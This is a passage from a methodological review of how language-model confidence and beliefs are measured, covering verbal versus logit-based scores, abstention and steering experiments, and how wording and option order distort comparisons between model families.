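Versions of the same family differed about as much as different families did. The correlation rose from 0.057 in Llama 3 to 0.126 in Llama 3.1, and fell from 0.340 in Qwen2.5 to 0.218 in Qwen3. Both Qwen versions are above the family's average of 0.180, so the family and version comparisons must use different models or settings. A researcher who tested one version of each family could therefore find a large or small difference between the families, depending on which versions she chose.

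Zhang and colleagues link these changes to the spread of the verbal scores. For the 8-billion-parameter base models, the standard deviation on the 0-to-10 scale rose from 1.16 in Llama 3 to 1.32 in Llama 3.1. For the 14-billion-parameter base models, it fell from 1.23 in Qwen2.5 to 0.71 in Qwen3.

Less spread can lower a correlation even if both measures track the same belief. Suppose that each score equals the belief plus an independent random error. If beliefs have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the errors have standard deviation $\tau$, the correlation between the scores is

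$$r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

If each measure has errors of 0.1 and beliefs vary by 0.2, the two measures correlate at 0.80. On a set of easy questions, where beliefs vary by only 0.05, they correlate at 0.20. Statisticians call this restricted range. Dividing every score by two would not lower the correlation, because the errors would shrink along with the differences in belief.

A rough calculation shows how much restricted range could matter for Qwen. Suppose that a one-point rise in the verbal score goes with the same average rise in the logit-based score in both versions, and that the scatter around this average is also the same. If the standard deviation of the verbal scores changes by a factor $u$, the correlation becomes

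$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

For Qwen, the ratio of standard deviations $u$ is 0.71/1.23, or 0.58, so the formula predicts a fall in the correlation from 0.340 to 0.20, close to the 0.218 observed for Qwen3. For Llama, it predicts a rise from 0.057 to only 0.065, but the observed value is 0.126. The change in spread could therefore account for the whole drop in Qwen but explains little of the increase in Llama. These predictions are only approximate because the standard deviations come from a single model size.

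Zhang and colleagues conclude from a regression that model family matters less than the distribution of the scores. More varied verbal scores went with higher correlations but also with larger distances, so more variation is not always an improvement. After adjustment, the estimated correlation was still 0.125 higher for Qwen than for Llama (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.242). The predictors overlap heavily, and the interval is too wide to show how much of the family difference remains.

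A low correlation between the two measures on questions that vary little in difficulty is weak evidence that they track different things, though saturated scores like those Cacioli found in small models are still a problem. A fairer test would use questions of widely varying difficulty, report the reliability of both scores, and hold the prompt fixed, since Kim and Kang found that the text before an answer can change the order of its logit-based scores.

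### Bets, searches and challenges

Comparing both measures with behaviour avoids treating either one as the standard. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence with action in seven models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, GPT and Gemini families.

In the first experiment, the models gave probabilities for events on the forecasting site Metaculus and then bet up to $100 on them at the market's odds. If a model puts an event at 70% and the market puts it at 90%, the model should bet against the event. No model bet in line with its own probability more than 79% of the time, whether the researchers measured that probability verbally or from logits. For GPT models, the figure was often below 50%. Each model chose the same side about 90% of the time under two different payoff rules, so the bets were not random.

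The models could apparently handle the arithmetic, since all but Gemma always chose the right side when they bet on a fair coin at unfair odds. But the later failures could still come from models simply backing the likelier outcome. Such a model would bet on the event in the example above, even though the price is too high. The coin toss could not reveal this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier.

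The models also saw the market's odds only when they placed their bets. A model that moved its estimate part of the way from 70% towards the market's 90% should bet less, but still against the event. Such updating could therefore explain bets of the wrong size, but not bets on the wrong side.

The second experiment gave models trivia questions and a search tool to use only if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues scored each model from −1 to 1 by whether it searched less often as its confidence rose. Most scores were moderately positive, but Mistral's verbal confidence and Llama's logit-based confidence failed to predict searching, with scores close to zero. In the third experiment, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models kept confident answers more often than unconfident ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so most reliably, while the Gemini models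 did so no more reliably than the small open models.

The table shows average results for each measure, including one based on repeated sampling.

| Measure | ECE | Consistency with action | Experiments included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-based | 0.428 | 0.472 | All three |
| Verbal | 0.127 | 0.361 | Betting and search |
| Sampling | 0.117 | 0.614 | User challenge, open models only |

The logit-based measure had by far the worst calibration but predicted action better than the verbal measure. The averages cover different experiments and, for sampling, fewer models, so the comparison is uneven. Still, good calibration evidently doesn't guarantee that a score will predict behaviour. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17 across the seven models.

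Pal and colleagues ask whether these failures come from poor measures or from models that have no stable confidence to act on, and they suspect both. Their results cannot separate the two explanations, because a stable belief would produce the same inconsistencies if the model reported or used it badly.

### Withholding an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) used a simpler action, abstaining from an answer. The design follows experiments in which rats judge a smell and then decide how long to wait for a reward. In the first stage, a model answers a multiple-choice question without being told that it can later abstain. A separate prompt shows the model its answer and asks for a confidence category, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or a number from 0 to 100. In the second stage, another prompt shows the question and answer again,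 and the model chooses whether to give a user the answer or abstain.

Kumaran divided the logits by a temperature fitted on separate questions, then used the resulting probability of the chosen option as the logit-based score. The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B without reasoning. Each answered 2,000 factual questions with four options and 500 harder questions with ten, which gives eight combinations of model and question set.

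The logit-based score was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the confidence categories and 0.51 to 0.68 for the numbers. Kumaran then computed a second AUROC, for how well each score separated the answers a model stood by from those it withheld, and subtracted the first:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

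The verbal confidence categories predicted the model's decision better than they predicted whether its answer was right. The difference ranged from 0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.13. The logit-based score predicted the two about equally well; the difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.14, with a median of 0.02.

The standard prompt falsely warned that some questions had no correct option. GPT-4o withheld 72% of its answers to the factual questions with this warning and 35% without it, but the verbal measures still mostly predicted decisions better than correctness when the warning was removed. Verbal categories added more information about later decisions than numbers did in the Gemma models, while numbers added more in GPT-4o and Qwen.

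Kumaran also tested four reasoning models on four question sets. The difference for the confidence categories was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. The logit-based score no longer had a clear advantage in predicting correctness, and verbal confidence did better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compute both. This fits the earlier point that measuring at one position misses the uncertainty about which reasoning a model will write.

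The comparison between the two measures was uneven because verbal confidence and the abstention decision both come from prompts that show the model its finished answer and ask the model to judge it. The logit-based score is taken as the model answers. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, verbal confidence shares part of its method with the behaviour it predicts. Testing a logit-based score such as P(True), for which the model also judges a finished answer, would show whether the difference comes from using words instead of logits or from judging an answer instead of producing one.

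### A mistaken estimate or a readiness to commit

Kumaran interprets verbal confidence mainly as a sign of commit-readiness, the model's disposition to stand by its answer. He also sets out a rival explanation, that a graded score can predict a decision better than it predicts the truth simply because the model bases the decision on the score.

Suppose a model reports 0.9 for 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and 0.6 for another 100, of which 60 are right. Its reports are perfectly calibrated. If it withholds every answer rated below 0.7, they also predict its decisions with an AUROC of 1. But their AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because many of the answers rated 0.6 are right and some of those rated 0.9 are wrong. The difference between the two AUROCs, 0.30, is larger than any Kumaran found for the confidence categories.

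To test this explanation, Kumaran used regression to remove the part of verbal confidence that the logit-based score linearly predicted. He reasoned that if verbal confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise that predicts neither correctness nor decisions. Across the eight combinations, the remainder of the confidence categories had an average AUROC of 0.47 for correctness but 0.66 for abstention. When he instead removed the verbal part from the logit-based score, the remainder had an average AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention.

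These results count against the idea that verbal confidence contains evidence about correctness that is not in the logits. But they don't rule out that verbal confidence expresses the model's own mistaken estimate of correctness. An error in that estimate would affect both the model's report and its decisions, while noise that enters only when the model writes its report would not affect its decisions. The invented example below has four equally large groups of answers. It assumes that the logit-based score is perfectly calibrated, that the model's belief differs from this score by an error unrelated to whether the answer is correct, and that the model reports its belief exactly.

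| Logit-based score and share right | Error in belief | Belief and verbal report | Decision if the threshold is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +0.15 | 0.95 | Give answer |
| 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.65 | Withhold |
| 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.75 | Give answer |
| 0.60 | −0.15 | 0.45 | Withhold |

Removing the logit-based score from the verbal report leaves only the error. This error predicts every decision (AUROC 1) but predicts correctness no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). This is an extreme version of what Kumaran found, even though the model's report is a sincere estimate of the probability that its answer is right.

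In some combinations, the remaining part of verbal confidence was lower for right answers than for wrong ones, with an AUROC as low as 0.40. Errors in belief could also produce this if they were largest on questions with an attractive wrong answer. Kumaran grants that a subjective estimate doesn't have to match the truth to count as confidence. His data therefore support the claim that verbal confidence is closely related to the decision, but they don't show whether a belief about correctness links the two.

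### Changing confidence inside the model

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence causes abstention or only correlates with it. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four answers and a fifth option to abstain. Using a separate set of questions, they subtracted the model's average activations when confidence was low from the average when it was high. They then steered the model by adding the resulting direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model answered new questions.

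The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered towards high confidence. In the study's statistical analysis, 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability between the answers and the abstention option, and 26% came from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

The size of the effect is less informative than it looks. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction they added already contained a tendency not to abstain. Their measure of shifted confidence also includes the probability of the abstention option, which is close to the outcome the measure is supposed to explain.

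Kumaran's later study avoids much of this circularity by taking the directions from the first stage, when the prompt did not mention abstaining. He computed one direction from differences in verbal confidence and another from differences in logit-based confidence, then removed from each the part it shared with the other. In Gemma 4 31B, steering towards low confidence along what remained of the verbal direction still increased abstention, and steering along what remained of the logit-based direction also changed how often the model abstained. Each measure therefore seems to capture something inside the model that can affect its decisions and that the other does not capture.

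He couldn't repeat this in Gemma 3 27B because the two original directions were too similar. Their cosine similarity, where 1 means identical directions, was about 0.80 at the most relevant layer, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4. So the internal states behind the two measures can overlap more in one model than in another, even within the same family.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. The probes predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Before the model had answered, the AUROC for the decision to abstain was only 0.68. It is not surprising that correctness was harder to predict after the answer, since the decision depends on the model's own state, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have learned.

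### Why a poor guide to the truth can be a good measure of belief

Verbal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, but this doesn't show that it is a poor measure of belief, because the model's beliefs may not separate them well either. If Model X is certain of ten answers and only six are right, a perfect measure of its beliefs gives all ten the same score and has an AUROC of 0.5. A score with a higher AUROC would be more useful for finding errors but would describe the beliefs less accurately.

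If belief is the state that guides action, then predicting decisions is at least as important a test of a belief measure as predicting correctness. Verbal confidence predicted decisions well in Kumaran's abstention experiments and less well in Pal and colleagues' experiments with bets and searches. Accuracy still matters, since it is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. A score that failed on simple questions the model otherwise handles well would be suspect.

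The logit-based score's higher AUROC shows that the model has information it does not report verbally. On this view, whether that information belongs to the model's beliefs depends on whether the model acts on it. Kumaran's results suggest that it does, because the part of the logit-based score unrelated to verbal confidence still predicted abstention. Neither measure alone captures everything that guides the decision to abstain, so a researcher with both should keep the logits even though the verbal score predicts abstention better.

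Predicting a model's decisions is also not enough to show that a report measures belief. A model might withhold an answer because it doubts it or because its training made it cautious, and the report could reflect both. Changing the stakes is one way to separate them, because the cost of an error should affect whether the model gives an answer but not the probability that the answer is right. Kumaran's prompts did not state payoffs. Smolin and Wilder varied them and found that a single latent number predicted decisions at several thresholds, which is better evidence that capable models' reports reflect a degree of belief.

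Differences in caution are a particular problem for comparisons between families. If one developer trained Model X to avoid errors and another trained Model Y to be helpful, X might report a confidence of 70 in an answer and withhold it, while Y might report 90 and give the same answer. Each model's report would agree with its own behaviour, even if both models had the same underlying confidence in the answer.

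## When wording and option order outweigh the effect under study

Researchers often look for effects of a few percentage points, such as the change in a model's belief after it reads new evidence, or the difference between two model families. But rewording the question or reordering the answer options can change the score by much more, even for the same model and proposition.

### A preference for the first option

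An option-order effect is a change in the score caused only by the order of the options. Suppose Model X must choose between "True" and "False" for the Canberra proposition. Its belief corresponds to log-odds of 0.4 for "True", a probability of about 60%. But the model also favours whichever option comes first, which adds 1.0 to that option's log-odds.

| | Log-odds of "True" | Probability of "True" |
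|---|---|---|
| No preference for a position | 0.4 | 60% |
| "True" listed first | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 80% |
| "True" listed second | 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 | 35% |

This 45-point swing is nine times as large as a 5-point treatment effect. If new evidence raised the model's belief from 60% to 65%, but the researcher moved "True" from the first option to the second after showing the evidence, the score would fall from 80% to 41%.

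Keeping the order fixed avoids that mistake but still distorts the size of the effect. The score rises by 3 points with "True" first and by 5 with "True" second, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less near 80% than near 50%.

Averaging the log-odds from both orders recovers the belief exactly in this example, because (1.4 − 0.6)/2 is 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 60%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 58%, which is close enough here, but with a position preference of 3.0 the same method would give 52%.

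Using the same option order for both families doesn't make them comparable either, because they may prefer different positions. Suppose Model Y has the same belief as Model X but adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the last option. With "True" first, X scores 80% and Y 48%. With "True" second, X scores 35% and Y 71%. Averaging the log-odds over both orders gives 60% for each model.

Option order matters less when the model is more confident. If Model X's log-odds were 4 (a probability of 98%), the same preference for the first option would make the score vary only between 95% and 99%.

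### Why more questions don't remove a wording effect

Wording is harder to balance than order because there is no complete list of possible wordings. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, offers a way to calculate how much the choice of wording matters. It divides the variation in scores among features of the measurement, such as wording, and then estimates how well a result would hold up with a new sample of those features.

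Take an experiment with a control arm and a treatment arm, both of which use the same $n$ items (propositions or questions) and the same $K$ wordings. The score for item $i$ under wording $k$ is

$$y_{tik} = \mu + a_i + w_k + g_{ik} + t\,(\tau + b_i + d_k) + e_{tik}$$

where $t$ is 0 in the control arm and 1 in the treatment arm. The researcher wants to know $\tau$, the average treatment effect. The terms $a_i$, $w_k$ and $g_{ik}$ are the effects of the item, the wording and their combination on both arms. The treatment works better or worse than average by $b_i$ on item $i$ and by $d_k$ under wording $k$, and $e_{tik}$ is noise. Subtracting the control score from the treatment score leaves

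$$D_{ik} = \tau + b_i + d_k + \epsilon_{ik}$$

The wording effect $w_k$ has cancelled. A wording that raises every score by 20 points therefore does no harm, provided that both arms use it. The wording-by-treatment interaction $d_k$ remains. If the items and wordings are random samples, the average of all the differences has the standard error

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{nK}}$$

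where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the corresponding term. More items shrink the first and last terms but leave the middle one alone. If $\sigma_d$ is 8 points, the standard error with one wording is at least 8 points, and with sixteen wordings it is at least $8/\sqrt{16} = 2$ points. The table adds invented values of 20 points for $\sigma_b$ and 40 for $\sigma_\epsilon$.

| Items | Wordings | Replies per arm | Standard error (points) |
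|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 8.0 |
| 400 | 16, each used for 25 of the items | 400 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 16, each used for all the items | 6,400 | 2.3 |

The third design costs no more than the first but has less than half the error. (Each item appears under only one wording, so the last term of the formula becomes $\sigma_\epsilon^2/n$.)

A researcher who uses only one wording can't detect the problem from her own data, because every difference contains the same $d_k$. She would calculate a standard error of 2.2 points from the variation between her 400 items, but the true standard error is 8.3 points. An effect of 5 points would therefore look statistically significant even though it is smaller than the true standard error. To reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, half the size of the effect, she needs at least 11 wordings, however many items she has.

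The same formula applies when comparing families. The two arms are then two models that answer the same prompts, and $d_k$ is how much wording $k$ favours one of them.

### Survey format and differences between countries

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared the effect of survey format with differences of opinion between countries. The researchers took 180 survey questions, each with four ordered options, that people in 15 countries had answered, and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They reversed the order of the options, and asked for either the number of the chosen option or its full text. The scores describe the opinions the models expressed, not their confidence.

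Both changes shifted the answers of all five models, often by more than the standard deviation between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). So two studies that used different formats could report that the same model's opinions resemble those of different countries.

One step on a four-option scale is 0.333, so a shift of 0.114 is what would result if about a third of the answers moved one step in the same direction. A habit of answering "2" could produce this shift, because "2" might mean "rather important" in one order and "not very important" in the other.

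Some format changes mattered much more than others. In a second experiment, the models judged pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist, on a scale from −1 to 1. Switching between scales with four, five and six categories had effects of at most 0.088 by Khan and colleagues' measure. Asking the models for their reasons before the rating had effects of up to 0.770, though the effect was only 0.015 for one of the six cultural dimensions.

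Khan and colleagues also revisited a claim about GPT-4o by Mazeika and colleagues, who had forced the model to choose between two outcomes and concluded that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues offered five categories with a neutral one in the middle, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison between 11 countries. When they offered four categories and no neutral one, it favoured some countries over others.

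This doesn't show that the forced choices were random. A person with a slight leaning might also say "no preference" if allowed to. The researchers had also presented each pair in both orders, so a simple preference for the first option can't explain the pattern. But the two formats measure different things, so a result from one doesn't justify a claim about the other.

### Preferences measured with five instruments

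Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied generalizability theory to models' preferences. It is a single-author paper from a research sprint, and it does not measure belief or confidence. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, human oversight and repetitive work, and used five instruments:

- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a prediction of the model's own forced choice
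- a series of offers that combine points with a rising cost, described in numbers
- the same kind of series, described in words
- a direct request for the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another.

Models can differ in how they rank the outcomes in two ways. Some differences appear whichever instrument the researcher uses, and Hung estimated their variance at 0.0279. Others change with the instrument, and their variance was 0.1963. The instrument-dependent share of the variance that distinguishes the models is therefore

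$$\frac{0.1963}{0.1963 + 0.0279} = 87.6\%$$

Noise alone would make this share greater than zero. Hung simulated 200 studies in which all five instruments measured the same preferences. The share averaged 27.8% and was below 36.5% in 95% of the simulations. Its highest value was 44.2%, about half the observed figure.

The result covers only five of the eight models (GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek), because the calculation needs a score for every combination of model, instrument, outcome and repetition. Hung excluded Claude, Llama and Hermes, which has the same base weights as Llama but different post-training. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions, and 32.4% of Hermes's replies hit the length limit. The share was between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung left out any one of the five models, any one instrument, or four outcomes that fitted the verbal scale poorly.

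The instruments differ in what they ask as well as in how they phrase it, so we can't conclude that 87.6% of a belief score comes from its wording. Forced choices and predicted choices ranked outcomes almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), and the numerical and verbal series of offers also agreed well (0.86). But forced choices correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical series and −0.29 with the verbal one. A forced choice measures which outcome a model prefers, while a series of offers measures how many points it would give up, so the rankings can differ.

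The five models also had similar preferences. Their average rankings correlated at between 0.62 and 0.95, so the restricted-range problem arises again, with little variation between models for the instruments to measure. The estimated reliability across instruments was 0.89 for human oversight, where the models did differ consistently, and zero for weight deletion and three other outcomes.

The five instruments in the study measure a model's whole ranking with a reliability of 0.35. Hung also calculates that a reliability of 0.80 would require about 38 instruments. That figure assumes the other 33 would resemble a random draw from the same population as the first five. Choosing a well-validated instrument may be better than inventing 33 more.

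### A ranking that reverses with two worked examples

The prompt can also change which model scores higher on questions with right answers. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) measured the accuracy of 15 small open models on 2,365 school science questions. They used every combination of four wordings and four option orders, once without worked examples (zero-shot) and once with two (two-shot). With no examples, Llama 3.2 3B was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2 1.5B. With two examples, Qwen was 16.6 points more accurate. Both gaps were statistically significant after a correction for comparing many models at once.

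Averaging the two settings would put Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hide the reversal. Across four question sets, Li and Ni found 16 reversals among 270 comparisons between pairs of models, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them.

However, 15 of the 16 reversals involved Llama 3.2 3B, so they are not 16 independent signs of fragility. On the science questions, the two examples cut this model's average accuracy from 88.5% to 67.7%, apparently because of their layout. In the main experiment, the examples were in the same message as the question. When the researchers presented them as earlier turns of the conversation, with the options in their original order, Llama's two-shot accuracy rose from 67% to 89%. They took the option letter with the largest logit as the model's answer, a method that earlier experiments had shown to be sensitive to format.

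A researcher who used only the first layout might have concluded that Llama models learn poorly from examples. The remaining reversal was between Qwen2 0.5B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, two versions of the same family.

### Studies in which order and wording changed little

The same experiment contains good evidence that many rankings are stable. In 221 of the 270 pairs, one model was clearly ahead in both settings. Li and Ni repeated their analysis with half of the option orders and checked whether each clear winner also led under the other half. The lead reversed in 1 of 1,305 checks. When they split the wordings in half instead, it reversed in 34 of 1,324 checks (2.6%). They then wrote four new wordings for the science questions, and only 1 of 93 clear winners fell behind on them.

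Reversing the options also had little effect in *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), which gave 17 models 15 questionnaires about authoritarian attitudes and recorded how often each model gave an authoritarian answer. When the models picked an option, their rates under the two orders correlated at 0.93, and the average rate rose by 0.03. When they wrote free answers, the correlation was 0.73 and the average rate fell by 0.03. A correlation of 0.73 means that one set of rates accounts for only about half the variation in the other, though random variation in the answers or in the models that graded them could explain part of the rest. Einwiller and colleagues' conclusion that order has no significant effect on their results is therefore too strong for free answers.

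Format mattered much more in some studies than in others, partly because the stable results are averages over many items, and some biases cancel in questionnaires. Questionnaires usually include items scored in opposite directions. For example, agreeing with some statements counts as authoritarian, and agreeing with others counts as anti-authoritarian. If a model favours "agree" because it comes first, its score rises on the first kind and falls on the second. The opinion questions in Khan and colleagues' study were not designed to be balanced in this way.

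Another reason is the size of the gaps. Li and Ni counted only pairs with a clear winner, and a model that leads by 20 points still leads if a wording lowers its score by 5. They also checked only which model led, not by how much. Even so, 5 of the 93 clear winners on the science questions fell behind under at least one combination of wording and order.

Scores for individual items are much less stable than averages. For each model, Li and Ni estimated how reliably one combination of wording and option order shows which questions are hard for the model. This reliability was at most 0.65 on the science questions and at most 0.62 on the other three sets. On those three sets, averaging over all 32 combinations of wording, order and number of examples raised it to at least 0.91 whenever it had started at 0.2 or higher. Studies of belief usually need scores for particular propositions, so these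 results give little reason to rely on one prompt, even if average accuracy hardly depends on the wording.

### Robust confidence and stuck confidence

Confidence in an answer can also depend on the wording. Kim and Kang's experiments showed this for answer likelihoods, and Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose a measure of it that works for verbal and logit-based scores alike. They hold the answer fixed, compute the standard deviation of the model's confidence across several equivalent prompts, and average over $N$ questions:

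$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SD}_i$$

If a model's confidence is 0.9 under half the prompts and 0.7 under the other half, the standard deviation is 0.1 and robustness is 0.9. In tests of five methods on nine models from five families, methods with good calibration or discrimination were not always robust.

A model that always gives a confidence of 95 has a robustness of exactly 1, so saturated scores look excellent by this measure. Xia and colleagues therefore also check whether confidence changes when the answer's meaning changes. In a simulation, a score that depended only on the question's difficulty had an AUROC of 0.83 but failed this check completely.

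For comparisons between families, the variation across prompts also has to be small relative to the differences between questions. A standard deviation of 0.02 across prompts is harmless if confidence ranges from 0.3 to 1, but it can reorder most of the scores if they all lie between 0.93 and 0.98.

### Balanced orders and sampled wordings

Balancing option order takes few prompts. Two options need two prompts. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC) are enough to put every option in every position once. A scale from "unlikely" to "almost certain" makes sense only forwards or backwards, so it needs two prompts. Researchers should also report the difference between orders for each model, because an average of 60% could come from scores of 60% and 60% or from 80% and 40%.

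A researcher who can see only the model's answers, and not its logits, can estimate each probability from repeated samples. But if all the samples for an item agree, the estimated log-odds are infinite. She can then average the shares of samples giving each answer and accept some distortion, or fit one logistic regression to all the items with a term for option position.

To control for wording, a researcher can collect a large set of paraphrases, draw a sample and use that sample for every model. Sharing the prompts is important because a difference in prompts can look like a difference between models. Li and Ni compared each model with itself, scoring it once on each half of the prompts, so any declared winner was an error. Their method, which requires a clear lead in both the zero-shot and the two-shot setting, declared a winner in 3.6% of these comparisons. Averaging the two settings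 produced a winner in 18.7%.

### A significance test that treats wordings as the sample

Using several wordings doesn't help if the statistical test ignores them. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) show how badly such a test can fail. They had ten Mistral and Qwen models play shoppers of different ages, occupations and incomes and say yes or no to a product a customer had asked for. As a check, they split 50 wordings of a request for sneakers in half and tested for a difference between the halves. Both halves describe the same product, so a test at the 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time.

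The sign test counts how many shoppers favour each side. It treats the shoppers as independent, even though one model plays them all and an appealing phrase tends to move many of them in the same direction. With 50 shoppers, five wordings per side and five repetitions, the test found a difference in 35% to 71% of samples, excluding one model that always said yes.

Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test that takes the wording as the unit. It works in three steps:

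1. For each wording, average the difference between the two sides over all the shoppers.
2. Average these differences over the wordings.
3. Flip the sign of each wording's difference at random, many times, and count how often the new average is at least as far from zero as the real one. That share is the p-value.

To compare two models, the first step would use the gap between their average scores under each wording as the difference. If the gaps under six wordings are 4, 6, 3, 7, 5 and 5 points, the average is 5. Only two of the 64 possible sign patterns, all plus and all minus, give an average that far from zero, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. In the sneaker check, the permutation test found a difference in 2% to 7% of samples under the same conditions.

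The test needs at least six wordings to reach significance at the 5% level. With five, there are only 32 sign patterns, so an exact p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or about 0.06. With one, flipping the sign never changes the size of the average, so the p-value is always 1. Adding shoppers therefore can't make an effect significant at the 5% level with five or fewer wordings, contrary to Helm and Priebe's claim that enough shoppers will reveal any real effect with any fixed number of wordings.

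The check also gave the two sides different wordings, so the wording effects could not cancel. When two models answer identical prompts, any wording effect they share cancels, and the sign test could fail only if wording affects the models differently. Its false-positive rate might then be much lower than 35% to 71%.

For the same total number of queries, adding wordings helped more than adding repetitions. When Helm and Priebe compared sneakers with boots, the permutation test detected a preference in the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model in 67% of samples with 20 wordings and five repetitions, but in only 16% with five wordings and 20 repetitions. Some of that gap must come from the test itself, which has trouble detecting preferences with only five wordings. But the standard-error formula also favors more wordings, because repetitions reduce only the noise within each wording.

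They also report that this Mistral model preferred sneakers and a Qwen model of the same size preferred boots. But with 50 shoppers and 20 wordings, the test detected the Qwen model's preference in only 7% of samples, hardly more than chance. The evidence that the two models have opposite preferences is therefore weak.

### Which features to average over

Averaging over wordings helps, but averaging over the number of worked examples hid the reversal between Llama and Qwen. Li and Ni propose averaging over a feature if the reported result doesn't name it and its values are interchangeable. If the result names the feature, as in "two-shot accuracy", they propose reporting separate results for each value. Researchers have to decide between the two before the analysis, so that they can't choose whichever gives the better result.

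Li and Ni recommend reporting each setting separately when it is unclear whether to average, because wrongly averaging can produce a false winner, while wrongly separating only makes real differences harder to detect. In simulations where one model was better in both settings, their method, which compares models separately in each setting, gave the right verdict for 89.5% of pairs, and averaging found a difference for nearly all of them.

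They apply the rule to wording, option order and the number of examples. The table extends it to other features of belief measures.

| Feature | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Order of the options | Average |
| Paraphrases with the same meaning | Average |
| Number and layout of worked examples | Separate results |
| Reasoning before the answer | Separate results |
| Neutral option | Separate results |
| Response scale, and verbal or logit-based measure | Separate results |
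| Role that the model plays | Separate results |

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the last row in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. They had ten models take part in 12 classic experiments on human behaviour. Telling the models to act as human participants brought the results closer to the human findings for 15 of 45 hypotheses and further away for another 15. The small average change hid these shifts in both directions.

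The first half of the rule is weaker than the second because it depends on reporting habits. Even if researchers stopped reporting the number of examples, zero-shot and two-shot prompts would still not be interchangeable. By the same standard, results from Hung's five instruments should be reported separately, and the variance across them is not just measurement error.

### Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning

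All these remedies assume that the researcher can recognise a paraphrase. Helm and Priebe had a Mistral model write and check their 50 requests for sneakers. The list includes "I'm interested in buying a pair of running shoes" and "I'd like to buy some comfortable athletic shoes". A shopper could want sneakers but not running shoes, so some of the variation that Helm and Priebe treat as an arbitrary effect of wording may be a sensible response to a request for a different product.

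Propositions raise the same difficulty. "More people live in Canberra than in Hobart" is a safe paraphrase of the original, but "Canberra is bigger than Hobart" could refer to area, so a model can give it a different probability without being inconsistent. "Hobart has fewer inhabitants than Canberra" is logically equivalent to the original but may be harder for a model to process. If its score differs, either the model is incoherent or the measure has failed, and the researcher should count the difference as an error.

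Including a false paraphrase makes the wording effect look larger than it is. It also changes the quantity under study, because the average then partly measures belief about area. But if the selection is so strict that every wording is a near copy of the first, $\sigma_d$ will look too small, and the standard error will be a poor guide to how the result would change under another researcher's prompt.

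Researchers can check that two wordings mean the same thing by asking people who haven't seen the scores whether each implies the other. A language model can do this more cheaply, but one from a family under study may share that family's misreadings. A wording that shifts every model's scores in the same direction may well have a different meaning, while one that shifts only a single family's scores is more likely to reflect how that family handles the phrase. But models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they can also share a quirk. Researchers should therefore settle the list of paraphrases before they see any scores, because dropping inconvenient ones afterwards would let them choose the result.

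## Whether a score means the same in two families

A researcher who balances option orders and samples paraphrases carefully can still misjudge which of two families holds the stronger belief. Averaging over prompts removes effects that vary between prompts, but not a habit that a family shows under every prompt, such as stating high numbers. Psychologists have the same problem when they give one questionnaire to people in two countries, and have developed a formal account of when the scores are comparable.

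### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply to language models a definition of measurement invariance that William Meredith published in 1993:

$$F(x \mid \xi, g) = F(x \mid \xi)$$

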